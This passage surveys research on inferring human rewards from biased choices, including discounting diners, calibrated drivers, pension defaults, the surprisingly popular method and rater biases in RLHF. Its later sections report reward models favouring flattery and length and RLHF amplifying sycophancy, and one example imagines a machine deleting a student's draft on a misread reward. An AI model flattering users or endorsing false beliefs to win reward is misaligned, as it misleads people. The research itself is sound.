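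An observer can also try to learn how a demonstrator plans instead of assuming it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this by training a neural network to imitate a biased demonstrator's planning. Learning the planning process could lead to better inferences about rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network could only approximate exact planning, and the loss from this approximation was far larger than the gain from learning the bias. The paper recommends combining flexible learning with what psychologists know about human biases.

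Economists have reached a similar position. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the choice models behind RLHF to Daniel McFadden's work in 1974. It warns that a reward function learned from comparisons can produce useful behaviour without measuring people's welfare, and that interpreting it as a measure of welfare would require further assumptions.

A weak assumption can be true without revealing a shared bias. In the voting example, people are right more often than not, and an observer who assumes this will correctly trust the majority on four questions out of five. But the assumption doesn't identify the fifth question, on which most people are wrong. To identify it, the observer needs information from outside the votes about where people go wrong.

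## Ways to correct a shared bias

The three raters in the earlier example overvalued an extra paragraph by 2 points on average, which put its fitted weight at 4 instead of 2. An observer who knew the size of this bias could subtract it and recover the true weight. That knowledge may come from psychology, tasks with known right answers, people who resist the bias, or judges who don't share it, but it can't come from the raters' choices.

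### Using a known model of the bias

If psychologists have measured a bias, an observer can build it into the planner. Evans and colleagues did this for hyperbolic discounting. They added a discount rate k to the simple formula given earlier, so that a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value.

The observer also has to model whether people foresee that their preferences will change as a reward gets closer. A naive planner assumes their future self will weigh the options as they do now, while a sophisticated planner predicts the change and plans around it.

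Suppose a diner values a donut at 10, and the nearest donut shop is 3 minutes away. The short route to a vegetarian café takes 6 minutes and passes another donut shop after 4. A route that avoids that shop takes 8 minutes. With k = 1, the diner's path implies the following about the café's value.

| Type of diner | Goes to the nearest donut shop | Sets out for the café but stops for a donut | Takes the long route to the café | Takes the short route to the café |
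|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't discount | Below 10 | Never happens | Never happens | Above 10 |
| Naive | Below 17.5 | 17.5 to 30 | Never happens | Above 30 |
| Sophisticated | Below 22.5 | Never happens | 22.5 to 30 | Above 30 |

For example, if the café is worth 20, a naive diner initially values it at 20/7 = 2.9 and the nearest donut at 10/4 = 2.5, so heads for the café. At the door of the second donut shop, the donut is worth its full 10, while the café, 2 minutes further on, is worth only 20/3 = 6.7, so the diner eats the donut instead. An observer who ignored discounting would conclude that the café was worth less than 10.

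An observer who knows the bias can learn more from a biased diner than from an unbiased one. The unbiased diner's walk to the café shows only that the café is worth more than 10, whereas the sophisticated diner's detour shows that it is worth between 22.5 and 30. Chan, Critch and Dragan studied this effect in *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (2021). Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), report its finding that knowing a demonstrator's type of irrationality can make the inferred reward more accurate than it would be with an optimal demonstrator.

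The benefit depends on knowing how strong the bias is. If k were 0.5 instead of 1, a naive diner who gave in would value the café at between 16 and 20, not between 17.5 and 30. Evans and colleagues didn't fix k in advance. They calculated how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs, noise, discount rate and type of planner were, given the diner's trips. For the diner who chose donuts twice in three outings, this gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café. The probability is higher if the observer initially assumes that very noisy choices are unlikely.

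Evans and colleagues showed the same three outings to 50 people, and 27 inferred a preference for the café. A split of 27 to 23 could easily arise by chance, but it suggests that many people don't simply count visits. In another experiment, 71 people explained a single trip without knowing whether the diner had accurate beliefs. They judged false beliefs and ordinary tastes more plausible than temptation, and the model's results matched. To correct for temptation, an observer therefore needs to know what the diner knew and to make the normative assumption that the undiscounted values are the ones that count.

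Correcting for the wrong bias can lead to absurd conclusions about what a person values. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who blamed hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

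### Calibrating on tasks with known rewards

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to plan as the demonstrator does, rather than choosing a bias in advance. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and they tested two methods. The first learns the planner from tasks where the person's reward function is already known, then looks for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in other tasks. The second has no known rewards and assumes that the person is close to optimal. It trains the network to copy simulated optimal planners, then adjusts the network and the rewards together. Without the initial training, the second method's inferred rewards were nearly useless.

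The demonstrators were simulated planners in random mazes of 14 × 14 squares. One was optimal, one was a naive discounter, one was a sophisticated discounter, one looked only a few steps ahead, and the other two were overconfident and underconfident, respectively, that their moves would succeed. Each had a noise-free version and a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule. The method with known rewards received 7,000 demonstrations with rewards and inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. The table shows the average share of the maximum reward that an ideal planner would earn by following the inferred reward function.

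| Method | Noise-free demonstrators | Noisy demonstrators | All demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned planner, without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network that assumes optimal choices | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choices | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Exact planning, with no learned bias | 96% | 48% | 72% |

With noise-free demonstrators, learning the planner did no better than assuming optimal choices. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, even if bias affected the route. Exact planning did better than both. For the noise-free optimal demonstrator, it earned 98% of the maximum, against about 87% for the learned planners, so the researchers judged that approximate planning greatly reduced performance.

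The results for noisy demonstrators were the opposite. Exact planning did badly, presumably because it treated random mistakes as deliberate choices. When the demonstrators were noisy discounters, the method with known rewards earned about 99% of the maximum reward, while the network that assumed Boltzmann choices earned about 76%. Exact planning with the right amount of noise would have been a fairer comparison, but the experiments didn't include it.

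If the true rewards for some tasks are known, the observer can detect a shared bias by comparing people's judgments with those rewards instead of with one another. The observer still has to decide how the bias carries over to new tasks. Suppose a study has established that an extra paragraph in a news summary is worth 2 points, but raters treat it as worth 4. The bias could be adding 2 points or doubling the value. If the same raters treat an extra paragraph of medical advice as worth 7 points, its true value is 5 in the first case and 3.5 in the second.

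In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues calibrated real people in a driving simulator. Participants watched recorded drives and turned a steering wheel to show how the car should have steered, while a path-planning program computed the correct steering for each moment. Using data from 76 people, the researchers trained a neural network to predict, from a short numerical profile of a person's habits, how their steering would differ from the correct steering. Another 42 people then completed the calibration drives, which gave the network their profiles, and taught the car a new task, reaching an orange ball without hitting any obstacles.

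On the calibration drives, the network improved the new participants' steering by 38%. In the new task, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with DAgger, a standard method that assumes people's corrections are right. The profiles reflected how late people steered and how much they over- or under-corrected. The method's advantage tended to be larger the later people steered. If everyone steered late, the network could learn that too, because it compares people with the path planner rather than the average driver. But it would also treat a cautious driver's wide turn around an obstacle as an error. Schrum and colleagues assume that people's habits stay the same from task to task, and their new task resembled the calibration drives.

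In that experiment, the researchers told people what the goal was. This kind of calibration measures how poorly people pursue a goal, but not whether they have overlooked something that matters to them. If a researcher told park visitors that trampling flowers would lose them 4 points, the visitors would walk round the flower bed, and the researcher wouldn't learn that they forget about the flowers when nobody mentions them.

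### Learning from people who resist the bias

Even when nobody knows the true reward, some people may resist the bias. They may correctly predict that most others will disagree with them, or they may choose the same option under every frame. A frame is a feature of the presentation that shouldn't affect what people want, such as which option they get if they do nothing. The economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck developed the second idea in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020).

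Suppose a firm randomly assigns new employees to one of two enrolment rules for the same pension. Under one rule they must sign up to join, and 50% join. Under the other they join unless they opt out, and 90% join. If a default never pushes anyone towards the opposite choice, the firm can infer, without seeing anyone choose under both rules, that 50% of employees would join under either rule, 10% would stay out under either, and 40% would follow the default. Of the 60% whose choice doesn't depend on the default, five-sixths therefore want the pension.

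The firm can't tell from these choices what the other 40% want. The share of all employees who want the pension could be anywhere from 50%, if none of that group want it, to 90%, if all of them do. The firm could assume that the group resembles the consistent choosers, but people who resist a default may have stronger preferences or more to gain from the pension.

Comparing similar people can reduce this selection problem. Suppose half of the employees are older. Among them, 80% choose consistently, and 90% of those consistent choosers want the pension. Among the younger half, 40% choose consistently, and 70% of those want it. If employees of the same age have the same preferences on average whether or not they follow defaults, 80% of all employees want the pension, compared with 83% of the consistent choosers.

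Another way is to find something, such as a reminder, that makes more people choose consistently without changing what they want. Suppose a reminder raises the share of consistent choosers from 60% to 80%, and only half of the additional choosers want the pension. The employees who still follow the default may also be less keen on the pension, but this is a guess because their preferences remain hidden.

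The approach corrects only errors that depend on the frame. Employees who underestimate how long they will live may make the same mistake under both rules and so look like reliable choosers. The researcher also has to know which frame to vary. A researcher could clear the snow from the park for half of the visitors, but would have little reason to unless they suspected that the snow hid something.

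### Bringing in an outside judge

Asking another judge helps only if that judge's answer depends on whether the group is right. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, used this principle to design a method for checking labels from people or language models. The method tracks the probability that the current label is right together with the probability that a shared bias is present. At each step, it can accept the label, request a review or a new label, send the case to a more reliable arbiter, or leave it unresolved. It chooses the option with the lowest expected total cost, including the cost of mistakes.

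In their model, a reviewer approves a right label with probability σ(w + s) and a wrong one with probability σ(−w + s). Here w measures how well the reviewer can tell right from wrong, and s is the push from a shared bias. If w is 1.1 and the bias, when present, adds 2.2 in favour of the current label, the reviewer approves it with these probabilities:

| | No shared bias | Shared bias favours the label |
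|---|---|---|
| Label is right | 75% | 96% |
| Label is wrong | 25% | 75% |

Reviewers approve a right label 75% of the time when they don't share the bias, and a wrong label 75% of the time when they do, so no number of reviews can distinguish the two cases. Suppose the label starts with a 60% chance of being right, and the bias has a separate 30% chance of being present. The two cases then have starting probabilities of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Enough reviews will rule out the other two combinations in the table, but the ratio of 0.42 to 0.12 never changes, so the probability that the label is right settles at 0.42 / 0.54, or 78%. A method that treated the reviews as independent would put it at 99.999% after 15 approvals and 5 rejections.

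A label from an outsider without the bias can help show whether the current label is right. If the outsider is right 90% of the time and gives a different label, the probability that the current one is right falls from 78% to 28%. If the outsider agrees, it rises to 97%. Yang and colleagues prove that a new label is informative on average even if its source partly shares the bias, unless the source's bias is as strong relative to its ability as the reviewers' bias is relative to theirs.

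Results on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a dataset for testing how well language models judge answers, come very close to this tie. Follow-up judgments supported 68.8% of the right initial choices and 68.5% of the wrong ones, so agreement was almost no evidence that a choice was right.

Yang and colleagues also tested the method on 40 factual claims, 8 of which started with the wrong label. Language models served as reviewers and labellers, and they all read a background note that could be misleading. Another model, the arbiter, looked up evidence without seeing the note. The method had only a slight advantage in accuracy. It ended with the right label for every claim, but so did several alternatives, and a version that treated reviews as independent made only one mistake.

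*The Hobbit* came out on 21 September 1937, but one claim was that it did not. The note gave the date as 22 September, and both a reviewer and a new labeller wrongly supported the claim. The method adopted the new label and gave it a 76% chance of being right. But it had also raised its estimate of the chance that the note was influencing the judgments, so it sent the case to the arbiter, which restored the right label.

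The method needs a list of possible biases and estimates of how strongly each affects the judges. In the test on factual claims, the researchers calibrated the model on 16 other claims with known answers. Bad estimates can make the method too cautious. In a test on health questions, calibration gave an estimated accuracy of 73% for the new labels, and the method left every case unresolved, although 80% of the new labels were actually right. Detecting a doubtful label also doesn't guarantee a better replacement. In LLMJudge, a dataset of relevance ratings, follow-up judgments supported right labels 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones, yet the replacement labels contained more errors than the originals.

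For questions about values, finding an arbiter who doesn't share the bias may be as hard as correcting the bias. Nobody can look up how much an extra paragraph is worth to readers the way they can look up a publication date.

### How accurate the model of the bias must be

No model of human error will be exact, and Hong and colleagues prove that a small mistake in the model can cause a large mistake in the inferred reward. In tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles, this can happen with any finite set of recorded actions. The inferred reward can be badly wrong even if the demonstrator is arbitrarily close to the assumed model and the recorded actions are the ones they were most likely to take.

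The proof uses a demonstrator who differs from the model only at the recorded actions. A single steering angle is a tiny part of the possible range, so differing at a few angles barely affects how close the demonstrator is to the model overall. But those angles are the only data, so the difference can completely change the inferred reward. Real people are unlikely to differ from a model only at the recorded actions.

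Hong and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. It requires a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the reward for an option never makes people less likely to choose it. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

(2 / c) × average divergence.

The divergence measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from the model's, and c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. Cutting the divergence to a quarter halves the limit on the typical error. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this seemingly natural condition. They also assume that only one reward function fits the data best.

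The guarantee can be very loose. If the model's only mistake is the discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ′ − γ| / [(1 − γ′)(1 − γ)],

where γ is the person's discount factor and γ′ the assumed one. With four actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.89 and 0.90, this limit is 7.3. A model that assumed people choose completely at random would have a divergence of at most 1.4, so the guarantee says little about this small mistake.

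Their experiments are more reassuring. In mazes and a spacecraft-landing game, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the assumed model approached the simulated demonstrator's biases. The researchers found the same pattern with 10 real players of the landing game, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. They trained a program to imitate the players and mixed more and more of its behaviour into a near-optimal model. But this kind of mixing always moves the model straight towards the correct one. In practice, a researcher might correct one bias and leave another that had been cancelling it out, which could make the inferred reward less accurate.

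Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring errors by the squared difference between reward parameters. That difference can be huge when preferences are the same, as when every reward is multiplied by 1,000, and tiny when they are opposite, as when the signs of very small rewards are reversed. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They prove that even the slightest error in the assumed discount factor, or in assumptions about where actions lead, can produce an inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one on this measure, which makes the two almost unrelated.

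The problem comes from rewards that cancel out. Suppose a reward function gives a bonus of 900 for entering a square and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, the penalty counts as 900 at the time of entry, so the square has no effect on behaviour. An observer who assumes 0.90 could therefore add the bonus and the penalty to any reward function that fits the person's behaviour, and it would still fit. If the person's discount factor is really 0.91, the penalty counts as 910, and each visit to the square has a net penalty of 10, which could outweigh everything the person cares about. A better estimate of the discount factor doesn't remove the danger. If the true value were 0.901, a bonus of 9,000 and a penalty of 10,000 would also give a net penalty of 10.

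These results are compatible with the experiments by Hong and colleagues. In each experiment, the unknown part of the reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so it couldn't include large bonuses and penalties that cancel out. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true one.

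They also show that the Boltzmann model tolerates an error exactly when the person still acts as the model predicts for some reward function that ranks policies almost as the true one does. A shared bias makes people act on v + b instead of v, so an observer can safely ignore it only if adding b hardly changes the ranking. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) had already proved a version that allows no change in the ranking.

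A wrong value of β is harmless by this standard because it only rescales the inferred rewards. For the same reason, a better value can't correct a ranking that a shared bias has distorted, at least when data are plentiful. When data are scarce, β also controls how strongly the observer relies on each choice. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether fitting β could partly make up for an unmodeled bias in that case.

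In one study, researchers gave simulated people known reward functions to pursue, fitted β to their behavior, and used that β to infer an unknown reward function from five further demonstrations. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, some paid too much attention to the most intense moment of an experience, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic. Fitting β led to better decisions than assuming β = 1 for the first two biases but not for optimism. Even where fitting β helped, knowing the actual bias often led to much better decisions. With optimistic people, the best-fitting β varied more from one reward function to another, so a value fitted to the known reward functions worked poorly for new ones.

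Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If an option is 2 points worse than the alternative under the true reward function, a person has a 12% chance of choosing it when β is 1 but only a 0.2% chance when β is 3. An observer who assumes the higher value may therefore reject the true reward function because of one mistake. In a study of seven people, fitting β improved inferences from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult to give. Fitting β made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

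## When the majority misleads

A majority can be wrong because most people lack a fact, because the same surface feature sways them, or because they all judged under the same poor conditions. Each cause needs its own remedy. If most people lack a fact, an observer can look for the few who know it. But a confident tone can mislead even people who could easily check the facts, and tired or distressed people may make choices they would not make when rested and calm.

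### When most people lack a fact

Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes. Philadelphia is a large, historically important city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found that weighting the votes by confidence didn't correct the majority's answer, because people on both sides were about equally confident.

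The "surprisingly popular" method therefore also has people predict how others will answer, then picks the answer that is more common than predicted. People who answered "yes" expected almost everyone to agree, and even those who answered "no" expected most people to say "yes". "Yes" received fewer votes than the average prediction, so the method picked "no".

To explain why this works, Prelec and colleagues imagine two possible worlds, one where Philadelphia isn't the capital and 60% of people say yes, and one where it is and 90% say yes. People know both figures but not which world they live in, so every prediction falls between 60% and 90%. The share who say yes must therefore be lower than predicted in the first world and higher in the second.

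Suppose the two worlds seem equally likely before anyone thinks about the question. Someone who leans towards yes then puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, and someone who leans towards no puts it at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%.

| | People who say yes | People who say no |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group | 60% | 40% |
| Confidence in their own answer | 60% | 80% |
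| Predicted share saying yes | 78% | 66% |

The average prediction is that 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73% of people will answer "yes". Only 60% do, so "no" wins because it is more common than predicted. Weighting votes by confidence would still choose "yes", by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Prelec and colleagues prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer. They model two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. On both, two-thirds of people say yes, the yes voters are 67% sure and the no voters are 83% sure, yet "yes" is wrong for Philadelphia and right for Columbia. The responses differ only in how people predict others will vote. People expect between 67% and 95% to say yes to the Philadelphia question, and between 17% and 67% to say yes to the Columbia question.

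The method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 items, which covered state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of artworks. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people usually predicted that answers would split nearly evenly, so the method could rarely overturn the majority.

The art prices show that a majority can be wrong even when everyone reasons sensibly. For a $100,000 artwork, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing the price above $30,000, but the majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they need strong evidence before they guess high. The log-odds rule for combining votes should include this prior knowledge only once, but a majority vote counts it once for every voter. The surprisingly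 popular method compensated by accepting a high price when about 25% of the panel voted for it.

### Later tests of the method

Forecasts have been harder to improve. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three studies with preregistered main analyses. The table shows the share of correct forecasts.

| | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
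|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games, all students | 54% | 51% |
| The same games, top fifth on a football quiz | 59% | 60% |
| 110 US election races, all participants | 79% | 80% |
| The same races, top scorers on a politics quiz | 80% | 83% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly keen followers | 66% | 67% |

The surprisingly popular method came out ahead only when people knew the subject, except for a one-race lead on the elections. The largest gain was three or four races, too few to rule out luck. Rutchick and colleagues also describe a 2018 study by Lee and co-authors in which the majority of self-declared football experts did better than the method. Nobody knows the winner of a future game, so an informed minority has less of an advantage than it does on questions about state capitals.

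Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026), in *SP-Rank*, found larger gains for rankings. They recruited 1,152 online workers to order countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by auction price, four or five at a time. Most also predicted how others would answer. For each possible order a, the method calculates the score

V(a) = f(a) × Σ g(b | a) / g(a | b), summed over every possible order b,

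where f(a) is the share of people who chose a, and g(b | a) is the share that those people predict for b. An order scores well if its supporters expect others to choose differently and the others don't expect anyone to choose it. In the Philadelphia example, "no" scores 0.4 × (1 + 0.66/0.22) = 1.6 and "yes" scores 0.6 × (1 + 0.22/0.66) = 0.8.

When people ranked four items and predicted how others would rank them, a standard voting rule put about 57% of pairs in the right order in the combined ranking of 50 items. Adding the predictions raised this to 77%. With a different voting rule, adding them raised the figure from 70% to 81%. The method needs reasonably detailed answers, though. When people named only their top choice and the one they thought would be most popular, adding predictions slightly lowered the second rule's score.

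In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove that the surprisingly popular method has no expected advantage over a majority vote for groups of language models. They estimate how each model would predict the others' answers from how its own answers correlate with theirs. They suggest that models have less of the systematic bias that the method exploits in people. Their main proof assumes that models err independently once the right answer is fixed, which excludes questions that mislead most of them together, but they extend their results to a more general setting without this assumption.

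### Can the method apply to values?

Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as how much artistic merit a work has. Their proof requires that a best answer exists and that each person's vote is evidence about it. Some questions about values nearly meet these conditions, because the people concerned want the same thing and differ only in what they know.

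Suppose that one in five visitors to the snow-covered park remembers the flower bed and goes round it. The others predict that 98% of visitors will walk straight across. Those who remember the flowers know that most people have forgotten them, so they predict 85%. The average prediction is 95%, but only 80% walk across, so going round is more common than predicted, or "surprisingly popular". The method would therefore choose the route of the visitors who go round, even though a skill estimate based on agreement would rate them as reliably wrong.

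The method would fail if those visitors didn't know that they were unusual. If they assumed that everyone remembered the flowers and predicted that only 5% would walk across, the average prediction would fall to 79%. Walking across would then be slightly more common than predicted, so the method would choose it.

More seriously, the same answers can arise when everyone knows the relevant facts. Suppose there is no snow, everyone sees the flowers, and a fifth of visitors mind trampling them more than the rest do. If people guess that only 5% of visitors feel this way, going round is again surprisingly popular. The method would recommend it to everyone, although four-fifths of visitors would rather walk across. The method can't distinguish knowledge that few people have from a taste that is more common than people think. The tests on rankings avoid this problem because Hosseini, Mandal and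 Puhan assume a single true order for each question.

Prelec designed a related scoring rule, the Bayesian truth serum, for subjective questions. It rewards people for accurately predicting how others will answer and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. It is meant to encourage honesty, but an honest answer can still be biased. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the rule to language models, notes Prelec's finding that the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero when people already know how common each answer is, or when they give the same answer for different reasons. The second condition could easily arise among raters, since one may choose an answer for its detail and another may choose it for its tone.

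The surprisingly popular method would be safer if an observer used it only for questions of fact. The observer could use it to find out whether anything lies under the snow, tell the visitors, and then let each of them decide how much that matters.

### When the same surface feature sways most people

Raters may have access to the relevant facts and still not use them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer in different tones and hid these instructions from the raters. Crowd workers marked the errors in each answer and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

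| Tone requested | Marked by crowd workers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found twice as many errors in the more assertive answers as in the less assertive ones, while the crowd workers marked less than a third as many. Using the most common verdict from several raters per answer did not remove this effect. The researchers weren't neutral judges, since they knew which effect they were looking for, but they would have had to be very wrong to reverse the pattern.

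Assertive answers also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This correlation alone doesn't show that tone raised the scores, because better answers may sound more assertive. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score far more than a factual error did.

Length can have a similar effect. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions and deliberately include flaws in some of the answers. One flawed answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress. The raters were 377 crowd workers and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries. Wu and Aji converted the raters' choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players.

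| | Crowd workers | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer of about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Answer of about 100 words with several major errors | 1025 | 892 |

By the Elo formula, these ratings imply that a crowd worker would choose the long, wrong answer over the short, correct one 58% of the time, and a graduate would do so 31% of the time. The graduates judged only 200 comparisons, so their ratings are less certain. Asking for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language improved GPT-4's judgments, but didn't significantly improve the crowd workers'.

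*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train several popular reward models. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These figures could partly reflect quality, because a writer who takes more care may also use more lists.

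Researchers rewrote answers to produce pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The majority chose the flattering version about half the time, but commercial language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. Overall, people slightly disliked the five features (an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model had learned to favour them (+0.36).

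In this case, the majority's judgments on controlled pairs helped expose a bias in the models. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained reward models on extra pairs in which the version with the exaggerated feature was always the rejected one. This reduced the share of cases in which the models contradicted the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. The improvement was modest, and the method required a list of features to correct.

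### How training amplifies a small preference

Even if a reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, the next stage of training can enlarge them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this happens when a model endorses a user's false belief. In the last stage of RLHF, the ideal result is a model that gives each answer with probability proportional to

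(original probability of the answer) × exp(k × reward of the answer).

The number k measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. It is larger when the penalty for moving away from the original model is smaller.

Suppose the original model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. If raters only slightly prefer the agreeing answer, choosing it in 55% of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores that answer higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. With k = 10, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(2.0), or about 7.4, so the trained model agrees with the false claim 65% of the time.

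When answers vary in reward, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(k × reward) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. As k grows, a few answers with very high rewards dominate this average. For example, suppose half of the original model's answers agree and the other half are corrections. Every correction has a reward of 1, while 95% of the agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other 5% have a reward of 3. With k = 1, training lowers the rate of agreement from 50% to 42%. With k = 2, it raises the rate to 74%. A developer who tested only light training, such as k = 1, would conclude that training with this reward model reduces agreement.

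Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested. They also derived the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement, which is a penalty on agreeing. A developer can apply this penalty only after identifying agreement as the problem. If the original model almost never agrees with false claims, training has little agreement to amplify.

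### Judging the whole by the average of its parts

A good overall impression can also mislead raters. A summary normally counts as faithful only if the source document supports every sentence in the summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected in *Averaging Bias* that annotators instead accept a summary when most of its sentences are supported.

The researchers tested this on four datasets with one human verdict per summary. Language models judged each sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0), and the researchers combined these judgments in two ways. The minimum is 1 only if every sentence is faithful, so it represents the strict rule. The mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one error gets 0.67. If the human verdicts correlate at least as well with the mean as with the minimum, this suggests the annotators were averaging.

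The test works only if the language models make few enough mistakes, because a single false alarm lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but barely changes the mean. If a model wrongly flags 10% of faithful sentences, a faithful summary of ten sentences has only a 35% chance of keeping its minimum of 1. The human verdicts could then match the mean better even if every annotator had followed the strict rule. Zhang, Feng and Zhou therefore calculated the error rate at which the test would become unreliable. The limits were 17.5% and 32.2% for two datasets, and any error rate below 50% was acceptable for the other two. They checked 492 sentences by hand and found that all five models were within the limits.

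The mean matched the human verdicts better for all five models on two datasets, and for three of the five on the others. Some of the differences were very small. More direct evidence comes from summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful. A manual review confirmed that 61 of 78 such sentences were unfaithful. Such sentences appeared in 40% of the summaries labelled faithful in one dataset, but in only 2% in another.

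Zhang, Feng and Zhou suggest that models trained on such labels may inherit the bias, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a long answer with one dangerous error could receive nearly as much reward as a flawless one. Asking annotators to judge each sentence would at least draw their attention to the error.

### When everyone judges in the same poor conditions

The order of the questions can change which model scores higher. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of raters to score the overall quality of answers, and another to check the same answers for specific errors before scoring them. Falcon scored slightly higher than MPT without the check (3.79 to 3.76 out of 5), but MPT scored higher with it (3.77 to 3.66). These differences are small and the groups contained different people, but the second group's scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error. A developer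 who used only one procedure could not tell from the scores how it had affected them.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional reassurance. Suppose a rater in a normal state prefers such an answer with probability p₀, strain raises this by δ, and a fraction f of all judgments come from strained raters. The recorded preference is then

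p = p₀ + fδ.

If p₀ is 50%, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the recorded preference for the reassuring answer is 53%. A Bradley–Terry reward model then scores that answer ln(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12 higher than the other. With k = 10, the final stage of training multiplies its odds by exp(1.2) = 3.3, so if the two answers would otherwise be equally likely, the reassuring one ends up at 77% and the other at 23%.

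The shift fδ would survive even if the raters were strained independently of one another. Shared conditions add a different problem, because they reduce the amount of independent evidence. For a workforce of N raters in groups of n, where judgments within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number of raters is

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If 1,000 raters fall into groups of 200 and errors within each group have a correlation of 0.1, their average judgment is only about as precise as that of 48 independent raters. A developer's estimates of people's preferences would then be much less precise than the size of the dataset suggests. Checking the reward model against new judgments from the same workforce wouldn't expose a bias the raters share, because those judgments would contain it too.

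These values are all illustrative. Researchers and journalists have documented severe strain among content moderators, who often work for the same kinds of contractors as preference raters. But nobody has measured whether or how often strain changes RLHF raters' preferences, or how strongly their judgments are correlated. The calculation shows how such a shift would pass into the trained model if it existed.

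Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that if their hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for reassuring answers should grow with exposure to distressing material. Models trained on the affected judgments should be especially reassuring to users in distress, but not to users asking neutral factual questions. They plan a pilot study with 200 prompts and three versions of one language model, but it will test only whether their measures of reassurance work. Finding the cause would require records of what raters had seen, or an experiment that varied their working conditions. Looking for changes during a shift would miss strain that stayed constant.

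### When the majority does well

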